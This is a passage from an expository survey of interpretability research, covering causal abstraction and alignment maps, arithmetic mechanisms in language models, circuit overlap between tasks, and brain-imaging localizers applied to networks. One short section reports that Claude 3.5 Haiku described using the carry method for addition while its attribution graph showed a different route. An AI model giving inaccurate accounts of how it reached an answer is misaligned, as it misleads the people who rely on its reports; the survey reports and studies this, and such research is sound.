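In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the test empty. With unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

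1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and for digital images.
2. Different inputs never produce exactly the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes it the clear winner.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
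5. The network solves the task, meaning that it answers every input correctly.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if the calculations have unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

The adding network shows why the proof works. Suppose its vector at one layer has only two numbers. The map gives each of the thousand inputs a code and writes it into both coordinates. The vector for (1, 2, 3) becomes (0.123, 0.123), and the vector for (4, 6, 9) becomes (0.469, 0.469). By the second assumption, different inputs have different vectors, so the map can turn each code back into the original vector. If there is no exchange, the network continues as usual and gives the correct answer.

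If the first coordinate stands for x+y, exchanging it gives (0.469, 0.123). No input produces this combination, so the designer of the map can choose which vector it becomes. The processing model requires an output of (4+6)+3 = 13, and the designer therefore picks an unused vector for which the rest of the network outputs 13. The third assumption guarantees that one exists. To make the network appear to add y and z first, the designer lets the first coordinate stand for y+z and picks a vector that gives 16.

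Doing this for every combination gives 100% IIA for either order. The map performs the addition after the exchange, and the network only has to be able to output the required number. The full proof repeats the construction at each layer and uses the spare neurons to carry the remaining information forward.

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. The construction is like a lookup table with an entry for every possible exchange, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

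### How well complicated maps work in practice

Sutter and colleagues then trained non-linear maps to see what researchers might find. The maps were reversible neural networks, whose calculations can run backwards. They tested them on the equality task and a version of indirect object identification.

The algorithm for the second task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

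| Network | Algorithm | IIA with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on the equality task | Compare both pairs, then compare the results | Close to 100% in every layer |
| The same kind of network with random weights | The same | Over 80% |
| Small network trained on the equality task | Store the identity of the first object | About 50%, no better than guessing |
| Pythia models with random weights | Find the giver's position, then output the other name | 100% |
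| Trained Pythia models that can't do the task | The same | High, but below the random models |

The Pythia models that failed to learn the task had 31 million and 70 million weights. They and the random networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The maps evidently learned to supply the answers themselves, so an IIA of 100% from such a map isn't evidence that the network can do the task.

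The algorithm that stayed near 50% shows that a map can exist without being learnable in practice. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the identity of the first object, but that the map was too small to use it.

In the equality task, the two comparisons are much easier to find in the first layer than in the third when the maps are linear. With non-linear maps this difference disappears, so where a researcher locates the comparisons can depend on the type of map.

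### Allowing only linear maps

The most direct response is to allow only linear maps. The proof requires a map that can assign an arbitrary code to each vector, and linear maps cannot do this. The main argument for linear probes, that a network's own components can easily read linear representations, also applies here. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a large non-linear map scored close to 100% from the start.

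Some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite small recurrent networks that memorize sequences of symbols, encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and its place in the sequence in the vector's length. But they knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly.

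Sutter and colleagues read the evidence differently, citing the finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. A circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can exchange the whole plane at once.

A more serious objection is that linear maps can also create false matches. *Parasite Features* shows this with an absurd algorithm in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. A competent model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", but the algorithm requires "are" for the woman.

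Suppose a vector holds two numbers. The first, $g$, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second, $n$, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the model chooses a plural verb when $n$ is above zero. The man's vector is (−1, −1) and the woman's is (1, −1). A linear map can replace these coordinates with $g+n$ and $g$. The sum $g+n$ is −2 for the man and 0 for the woman. If a researcher puts the woman's 0 into the man's run and keeps $g$ at −1, $n$ must be 1, and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb because the two original vectors differ only in gender, but the model chooses the verb from $n$ alone.

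In this example, exchanging one direction after a rotation can raise $n$ to at most 0, so rotations are somewhat safer. But the same study proves that rotations can also produce false matches, under stricter conditions. The problem is broader than the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, because the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb.

The study found the gender effect in Pythia-1b. It also examined the carried 1 in addition, which rotations had failed to isolate in Llama 3.1 8B. A slightly more flexible linear map isolated it using one direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a second, perpendicular direction that raised or lowered the answer by 10. Deleting both directions reduced accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random directions left it at 99.12% on average.

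If the model had lost the carry, it should have failed far more often, because 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits add up to 10 or more. The result is strong evidence that the model normally gets its carry from elsewhere, though other components may have compensated for the deletion. But the same kind of map could also use the carry to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which no sensible algorithm for addition would do.

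### Requiring predictions for new inputs

A lookup table doesn't work on inputs it doesn't contain. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on prompts with one set of names and tested it on prompts with entirely different names, the IIA was low. This result is a strong argument for judging a map by its performance on new inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a positive reason for the same requirement. Researchers want an explanation because they have seen only a small part of a network's behaviour and need to anticipate the rest. If a model checks whether a price lies between two limits by comparing it with each limit, the same steps should work whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which using linear maps to find the variables in such steps helped predict how models would perform on variants of a task.

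The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a relevant way. The maps for random Pythia models scored 100% on new test prompts, as long as the names had appeared in the maps' training prompts. The false matches in *Parasite Features* also carried over to test data. A decomposition that fails on new inputs may still be correct for the original ones, because the network may process the new inputs differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from one variant of a task often fail on another.

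### Counting the cost of a complicated map

Researchers could instead allow non-linear maps but penalize complex ones, as some already do with probes. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, for example, a map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers did so only later. The simplest map that works therefore gives some information about the network even when the IIA of a large map does not.

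Choosing between decompositions is difficult because there is no accepted rule for how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. For example, one decomposition might reach 90% accuracy with a linear map and another 96% with a two-layer map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the corresponding question in the debate about probes.

Preferring the simpler algorithm has similar limits. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation. Comparison with a random network is more useful. If a two-layer map reaches 95% on the random network, the 96% is weak evidence.

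### Accepting several explanations

Another option is to stop expecting a single correct decomposition. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever suits the problem. Someone who only wants to control a network's output can likewise use any decomposition that gives reliable control.

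Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only requires some correspondence between physical states and the program's states, almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger argument of this kind, because it holds even when the correspondence must preserve cause-and-effect relations.

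They accept the result and hold that a network implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps. With no restriction on the class, the network implements every algorithm. But they don't think every one of these algorithms is a good explanation. A contrived map may give perfect control over known inputs and still not help predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. They expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the kind of system and the task.

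This position is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which account to use in practice. The two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, whereas two accounts of a network often predict different results. For example, two adders that can't represent intermediate sums above 20 fail on different inputs if they add in different orders, so someone who needs to know when the network will fail can't accept both accounts.

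### Choosing between two decompositions

Suppose one decomposition of the adding network computes x+y first, another computes y+z first, and both have a high IIA. A researcher can compare them as follows.

1. Treat them equally. Use the same class of maps, the same number of exchanged directions, the same training inputs and the same number of attempts. Otherwise one may win only because its map was more flexible.
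2. Work out where their predictions differ, for ordinary inputs as well as for exchanges. If they agree on everything that matters for the purpose, use the more convenient one.
3. Score them only on exchanges that distinguish them. Suppose that they score 90% and 80% on 1,000 exchanges, but 700 of these have the same predicted answer under both, and both get all 700 right. On the other 300, the first is right 200 times and the second 100 times, so the real comparison is 67% against 33%.
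4. Test both on inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs, such as larger numbers or numbers written as words, provided that the network can handle them.
5. Fit the same kind of map to an algorithm that the network has no reason to use, such as one that adds 7 instead of 10 for a carry, and to a network with random weights. If these score nearly as high, the original scores are weak evidence.
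6. If both decompositions still pass, ablate the location of each intermediate sum while holding the other at its normal value, and then ablate both. If the answer survives each single ablation but not the double one, the network probably has two pathways that each suffice. If only one of the single ablations destroys the answer, prefer the decomposition that uses that location.

If the answer stays the same after the double ablation, the network probably gets it from somewhere else, and both decompositions may be wrong. If the tests remain inconclusive, the researcher should report both decompositions and the tests that failed to distinguish them.

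## Whether a task corresponds to one mechanism

People have one name for adding, so when they compare two decompositions of the adding network, they assume that it adds in one way. But it may have several mechanisms for addition, each of which covers some inputs or supplies part of the answer. It may also use one mechanism for tasks that people consider different, such as adding numbers and working out dates. In either case, "addition" would not name a separate unit of the network's processing.

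### Addition as a collection of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general method or by memorizing answers. They studied two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. The prompts were problems in the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =", and the researchers kept only those that the model got right.

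They first replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward block at a time with its output on a different problem. In Llama 3 8B, a few heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where feed-forward blocks from the middle layers onwards raised the score of the correct answer. This circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance when they set every other component to its average activation. In these feed-forward blocks, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, were enough.

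Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 160. Each rule is crude, but the only number whose score all three raise is 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

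They defined types of heuristic by hand and found that 91% of the most important neurons fitted at least one. That figure is hard to judge alone, because a long enough list of patterns would fit almost any neuron. Their ablations are better evidence. Zeroing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the correct answer.

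For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 45% of the important neurons were unique to that operation. At the level of neurons, even arithmetic is too broad a category to correspond to one mechanism in these models, and the researchers treated the four operations as having separate circuits.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They propose that these models represent a number as a position on several circles at once. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share one point, and on a circle with a period of 2, all even numbers do. The vector for a number $a$ is then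 approximately

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ determines how these nine terms appear in the residual stream. A circle combined with the straight line from the first term makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalized helix.

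To test this, they ran GPT-J on one sum and inserted a vector for the first number of another sum. Both sums had the same second number. They measured how much the insertion raised the score of the other sum's answer, at the layer where the effect was largest.

| Inserted vector | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The actual vector | 8.34 |
| Helix with nine terms | 7.21 |
| The nine directions that vary most | 6.13 |
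| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix preserved most of the information that GPT-J uses for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. For integer division and for multiplying by 1.5, the nine directions along which the vectors vary most worked better than the helix, which suggests that the vectors also hold information in some other form.

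When numbers are represented as points on a circle, adding them means adding their angles. With a period of 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. This method is called the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the final token position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer.

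Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence for what the model represents before and after the addition, but they infer the addition itself. Combining two angles would require a calculation such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, and they could not isolate one in the network. They also accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods that a model uses together, because the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

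### An approximate route and a last-digit route

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They found that one route estimates the size of the sum while another, running in parallel, works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. The model can therefore get the right answer without carrying a 1.

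*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes a similar division of labour, in which features with long periods give the approximate size of the answer and features with short periods determine properties such as whether it is even. It attributes determining these properties mainly to attention layers, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that feed-forward blocks contribute most to building the sum in GPT-J.

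### Where the accounts agree and conflict

In all of these accounts, the network combines several pieces of partial information about the answer instead of doing the column addition that children learn. The same neuron could appear in each account under a different name. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic for Nikankin and colleagues, part of a circle with a period of 10 for Kantamneni and Tegmark, and part of the last-digit route for Lindsey and colleagues.

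The main disagreement is about how the computation is organized. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues argue that an unordered collection of rules supports the answer directly, and that periodic features are only part of the mechanism. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

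Much of the disagreement over whether a model adds with one general procedure or many separate rules probably comes from the level of description, because neurons that each respond to certain sums can jointly produce a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports this for Llama 3.1 8B, where 28 neurons in layer 18 fall into groups and each group computes the sum for one period. Deleting the whole circle with a period of 10 could help settle the rest. If the model relies on a general procedure, the deletion should cause errors in the last digit at about the same rate for all sums. If it relies on separate rules, the error rate should depend on which other rules cover each sum.

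### What the model says about its method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the standard school method, but the attribution graph shows a different one. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

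An attribution graph leaves out part of the computation, so it can't rule out a carried 1 somewhere else in Claude. But when *Parasite Features* deleted the directions that seemed to hold the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, the model still added almost as well, which also suggests that it doesn't rely on carrying. A model's explanation is therefore a reasonable source of candidate steps, but very weak evidence that the model uses them.

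### Different processing models for different inputs

If a network has several mechanisms for one task, a single processing model will correctly predict the results of only some exchanges. Pîslar and colleagues found this in their version of GPT-2 small that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Up to layer 4, they could exchange each number separately, and by layer 11 only the total. In between, x+y had a higher interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) than y+z or x+z, probably because z is not yet available when the network processes y. But x+y was still only partly accurate, so no single order of addition describes what the network does in these layers.

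One solution is to combine processing models and apply each one only to the inputs it fits. Suppose there are six inputs, A to F. Exchanges under the model that adds x and y first succeed in both directions among A, B and C and fail for every other pair. Exchanges under the model that adds y and z first succeed only between D and E. Over all 15 pairs, the two models have interchange intervention accuracies (IIAs) of 20% and 7%. Each has an IIA of 100% on the inputs it fits, and together they cover five of the six inputs. F is assigned to a trivial model that produces the answer without intermediate steps.

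The researchers call the share of inputs outside the trivial model the strength of the hypothesis. Strength trades off against accuracy, since assigning every input to the trivial model gives a perfect IIA but explains nothing, while assigning every input to one detailed model makes a strong but often wrong claim. For each processing model, their algorithm ranks the inputs by how many exchanges succeed, then adds them to a group for as long as the group's average IIA meets a required level. It keeps the largest group and repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

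They also trained GPT-2 small on logical expressions such as "not (not True and False)", with 64 possible inputs. When the required IIA was 100%, one combination covered 75% of the inputs and another 88%, while the individual models covered about half or less. At 80%, each individual model covered every input, so combining them didn't help. On the sums of three numbers, combinations also covered more inputs than individual models when the required IIA was 90% or higher.

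A high IIA is weaker evidence here than usual, because the algorithm selects inputs because they pass the exchanges. Inputs can also pass by luck more easily when the only possible answers are true and false. A rule that predicts which group a new input belongs to would be more convincing. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the method with such a rule, in which the network adds x and y first if x is at most 3, and y and z first if x is between 4 and 6. Without such a rule, a combined model is closer to a list of inputs than to an explanation. Different groups also don't necessarily represent different methods. According to one combined model for the logic task, layer 10 holds a truth value before negation for some inputs and after negation for others, which could be the same method at different stages.

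### One addition mechanism for numbers, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* provides the clearest case of several tasks sharing a mechanism. Llama 3.1 8B answered ordinary sums and questions about months ("What month is six months after August?"), weekdays and 24-hour times. When the questions went no further than one full cycle, it was right 82% of the time on months, 92% on weekdays and 97% on hours.

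Distributed alignment search showed the same pattern in every task. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, exchanging either the starting month or the number of months to add gave an IIA above 95%. Just after the block, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and directions for the result appeared. This suggests that the block combines the two inputs.

They then exchanged activations between tasks. Inserting the result of 6+8 into a question about months should give "February", because the fourteenth month is February of the next year. Inserting activations from sums into the other tasks gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months the rate was about the same as the model's normal accuracy. In the opposite direction, inserting the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum should give 14. The model gave the predicted number, or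 that number plus 100, over 60% of the time and never gave a month.

These exchanges also show where some of the model's errors occur. For questions about months that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the exchanges still produced the correct sum (30 in this example). The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. Someone who studied only the months task might think the addition had failed too.

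The 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that block's neurons, work on all four tasks. But to change the answers by moving the sum around its circles, the researchers had to make the circles about ten times larger than normal. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the study, calls the evidence compelling but incomplete. Exchanging activations between tasks doesn't have this weakness, because the model itself produced those activations.

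### Overlap between circuits for language tasks

Broader categories are harder to test. Some neuroscientists distinguish formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story). They argue that the brain has a network of regions for formal competence. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looked for a similar division in five language models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

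The five formal tasks covered verb agreement, gendered pronouns, the use of words like "ever", category names ("Roses are a type of flower") and plurals of invented words. The functional tasks were indirect object identification, tracking which object is in which box, recalling the colours of objects, choosing a later year, and matching countries with capitals.

The researchers estimated how much each connection between components affected the answer, then added connections to a circuit in order of importance until it had a faithfulness of at least 85%. Faithfulness is

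$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the full model's performance, $m_\emptyset$ is its performance on an altered prompt, and $m_C$ is the circuit's performance when everything outside it has its activations from the altered prompt. Suppose the model prefers plural verbs by 0.8 after "The keys on the cabinet" and by −0.7 after "The key on the cabinet". A circuit that prefers them by 0.58 has a faithfulness of 1.28/1.5, or about 85%.

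The overlap between two circuits was measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, circuits with 100 and 200 connections that share 30 have an overlap of 30/270, or about 0.11. Each circuit's faithfulness was also measured on the other tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
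| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

If formal tasks shared one network, their circuits should overlap much more with each other than with functional circuits, but they overlap only slightly more. The overlaps are small, though larger than the roughly 0.01 expected for two random circuits that each contain 2% of the connections. Part of the overlap comes from feed-forward blocks, all of which appear in every circuit. Removing the connections that all circuits share at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

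The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task. The tasks about indirect objects, boxes and colours had an average overlap of 0.27, perhaps because all three require keeping track of a situation. By contrast, the circuit for simple arithmetic in Llama 3 8B had little in common with the one for choosing a later year, although people would call both mathematical.

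Running circuits on other tasks gave more support for the division between formal and functional tasks. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group, separate from the functional ones. The same happened when they built circuits from whole components or from individual neurons. Overlap and performance on other tasks can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits of 100 connections that share only 10 have an overlap of 0.05 (10 of 190 distinct connections), but those 10 may be the most important ones.

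Hanna and colleagues consider both measures valid. But even within a group, a median faithfulness of 0.11 means a circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another task. This is modest evidence that formal tasks have something in common, and fairly strong evidence against a single mechanism for all of them. The results may depend on the 85% threshold and the choice of tasks.

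### Should explanations start from human tasks?

One argument for starting from tasks is that they are explicit. Hanna and colleagues specify the prompts, the altered prompts, the expected answers and the measure of success for each task, so other researchers can repeat the analysis or dispute the definition. Claims about tasks can also be specific enough to be shown false, as happened with the prediction that formal circuits would overlap strongly.

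Studying a model task by task also helps answer practical questions. A company that wants a model to schedule appointments needs to know when it gets dates wrong, whether or not the network has a separate mechanism for dates. The finding that Llama often adds correctly and then picks the wrong month helps with this, although researchers discovered it only by comparing the task with ordinary addition.

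The argument against these categories is that they come from the way people think and may divide the network in the wrong places. Nikankin and colleagues say that researchers often impose human abstractions on models, and they apply this criticism to their own types of heuristic. They also note that column addition requires splitting numbers into digits, whereas the models they studied read 226 as a single token, so a method that seems natural to people may not suit such a network.

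Circuit searches can return a circuit for almost any set of prompts, which makes the problem worse. If a researcher mixed questions about capitals with sentences about keys and cabinets, the search would keep adding connections until the circuit reached 85% faithfulness on the mixture. Finding a circuit for a task is therefore no evidence that the task corresponds to one mechanism.

The defence makes a convincing case that researchers can use a human task to choose what to explain. But the objection is also convincing about what the explanation will look like, so they should treat the claim that the task has its own mechanism as a hypothesis. Several observations would count against that hypothesis.

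| Observation | Example | Likely revision |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges succeed within parts of the task but fail between them | Sums with small x pass under one order of addition, and sums with large x under another | Split the task |
| Exchanges with another task give the answer that a shared step predicts | The result of 6+8 turns the answer about months into "February" | Describe the shared step separately |
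| Ablating the task's components harms other tasks just as much | Removing "addition" neurons also ruins verb agreement | Stop calling the components specific to the task |
| Circuits from two samples of the task overlap no more than circuits for different tasks | Two sets of sums share as little as sums and capitals | Stop treating the task as a unit at this level |

Each observation needs a control. An exchange between tasks is informative only if exchanges from an unrelated task, such as naming capitals, don't have the same effect. Ablations should compare tasks that the model does about equally well, because it may fail first on whichever task is hardest for it. Circuits found from two small samples may also differ through noise alone, so the researcher should check that the difference persists in larger samples.

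## Contrasts, localizers and reverse inference borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists also ask whether a category such as language or arithmetic has dedicated brain regions. They usually start by comparing brain activity during two tasks. Researchers have since run these comparisons on language models, sometimes with the same sentences and stories that people read in the scanner.

### Subtracting one brain image from another

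The simplest design compares two tasks that have similar inputs and responses but differ in the processing between them. According to *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, if a region is more active in the task of interest than in the control task, the experimenter can have some confidence that the region takes part in a process specific to the task of interest. This method, called cognitive subtraction, applies Donders's method to brain activity instead of reaction time, and it needs the same assumption of pure insertion.

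Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) argue in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* that the assumption does not hold for the brain. Suppose people see either an object or a plain coloured shape, and either say "yes" or name what they see (the object or the shape's colour). The table gives invented activity levels for a region of the inferotemporal cortex, which helps people recognize objects.

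| | Says "yes" | Says the name |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shape | 10 | 10 |
| Object | 14 | 20 |

Retrieving a name raises the region's activity by 6 for objects (20 − 14) but by nothing for colours (10 − 10), so the whole 6 is an interaction. An experimenter who ran only the two object conditions would wrongly attribute the 6 to name retrieval alone. Friston and colleagues report this pattern from a real experiment, in which retrieving a name did not activate the region by itself but strongly changed its response to objects. They concluded that the region helps retrieve names when people name objects, which no single subtraction would have shown correctly.

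A simple comparison can also miss an effect completely. *Testing for interactions in multivariate data* gives the example of a drug that affects young and old people in opposite ways, so it appears to do nothing in a study that ignores age.

The table above is a factorial design, in which the experimenter runs every combination of the factors. Price, Moore and Friston (1997) recommend such designs in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* because they let the experimenter measure the interaction instead of assuming it is zero. The same data can also show which activity several comparisons have in common. However, the experiment is larger, since three factors with two levels each already require eight conditions.

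### Why subtraction fails in networks too

Transformer layers add vectors to the residual stream, so subtracting the stream in one condition from the stream in another exactly cancels any vector that a component adds in both. But what a component adds depends on its whole input, usually non-linearly.

Suppose a neuron detects that an addition needs a carry. Its activation is $\max(0, a + b - 9)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the last digits of the two numbers.

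| | + 21 | + 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 0 | 3 |

Subtracting the neuron's activation on 17+21 from its activation on 17+25 gives 3, which suggests that the neuron responds to the 5 in 25. But the same subtraction with 11 in place of 17 gives 0. We need the full table to see that the neuron responds to a combination of digits.

The rescaling step before each block creates interactions even between unrelated components. In simplified form, it divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). If another component adds 12 to the third number, the length rises to 13 and the result is (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two numbers are now less than half their previous size, although the other component added nothing to them. Attention has a similar effect because a head's weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others.

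Factorial designs work for networks as they do for brains, and they are much faster to run. Someone studying the carry neuron could test all 100 combinations of last digits in seconds.

### The localizer procedure

A localizer is a contrast between two sets of stimuli, used to select the units that respond more to one set. Neuroscientists use localizers to find a region in each person by its responses rather than its anatomical position. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) applied the standard language localizer to 18 language models and tested the selected units in ten of them.

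1. Run the model on 240 sentences of 12 words and on 240 lists of 12 made-up non-words.
2. Record every number in the output of every layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which makes 131,072 units.
3. For each unit, calculate how much more active it is on the sentences, relative to how much its activation varies.
4. Keep the 1% of units with the highest values, which is about 1,310 in Llama 3 8B.
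5. Set these units to zero and measure how much worse the model becomes at language tasks. Do the same with equally many random units.

The third step uses Welch's t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{m_S - m_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_N$ are the unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations, and $n_S$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of stimuli. A unit that averages 2.0 on sentences and 1.4 on non-words, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2, has a $t$ of about 6. A unit that averages 40 on sentences and 37 on non-words, with both standard deviations equal to 20, has a larger difference between its averages but a $t$ of only 1.6, because its activation varies so much within each set.

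The table shows average scores on three collections of language tests, in per cent, for four of the models.

| Model | Intact | 0.125% language units zeroed | 1% language units zeroed | 1% random units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

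One of the collections, BLiMP, tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. LLaMA 2 7B's score on it fell from 85.6% to 56.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When AlKhamissi and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to continue "The quick brown fox", it mostly repeated the word "fool". With random units zeroed instead, it completed the sentence normally.

Sentences have both meaningful words and grammar, while lists of non-words have neither. To separate these, AlKhamissi and colleagues also recorded the units' responses to scrambled sentences, which keep the words, and to sentences with made-up content words, which keep the grammar. New sentences and new lists of non-words completed the factorial design. The units responded much as the brain's language regions do, most strongly to normal sentences and least to unconnected non-words. They also responded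 less to equations and computer code than to sentences. This is fairly good evidence that the selected units are sensitive to language, though it doesn't show what they compute.

### The objection to setting units to zero

The ablation results are harder to interpret. Hanna and colleagues point out that activations are seldom zero, so zeroing a unit can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. If performance then drops, the unit may have been important, or the unusual state may have disrupted the rest of the network.

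The danger is greatest for outlier units, whose activations are far larger than the rest. Suppose such a unit averages 51 on sentences and 49 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 2 in both sets. Its $t$ is about 11, so a localizer is likely to select it. The difference of 2 may be unimportant to the network, but zeroing the unit removes about 50. The rescaling step then enlarges all the other numbers. In the same way, removing the 12 from (3, 4, 12) raises the first two rescaled numbers from 0.23 and 0.31 to 0.6 and 0.8. This would harm any ability, including those unrelated to language.

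Random units are a weak control for this, because few of them are outliers. In Gemma 2B, zeroing a random 0.5% of the units lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, while zeroing 1% lowered it by more than nine. The larger random sample may have happened to include a few units that the whole model depends on. A better control would use random units whose activations are typically as large as those of the selected units. The researcher can also set each unit to its average activation instead of zero, which would change the outlier above by about 2 rather than 50.

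The units are a questionable choice because they are single numbers in the residual stream, which need not have separate meanings. They are also not independent. Each layer adds to the previous vector, so a number that is very large after layer 10 is usually still large after layer 11, and the selected 1% may include the same few positions in the vector many times.

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge another difference between models and the brain, which is that people with damage confined to the language regions can often still calculate and reason. A model without its language units cannot understand any question put to it in words, so failing an arithmetic test would not show whether it could still calculate. The ablations are good evidence that the models need these units to handle text, but weak evidence that they have a separate language system.

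### Localizers for arithmetic and beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two localizers for reasoning. The first contrasts hard with easy arithmetic. In people, this contrast activates the multiple demand network, a set of regions that respond to many kinds of difficult task. The second targets theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, by contrasting ten stories in which someone has a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Both kinds of story involve outdated information, but only the false-belief stories involve what someone thinks.

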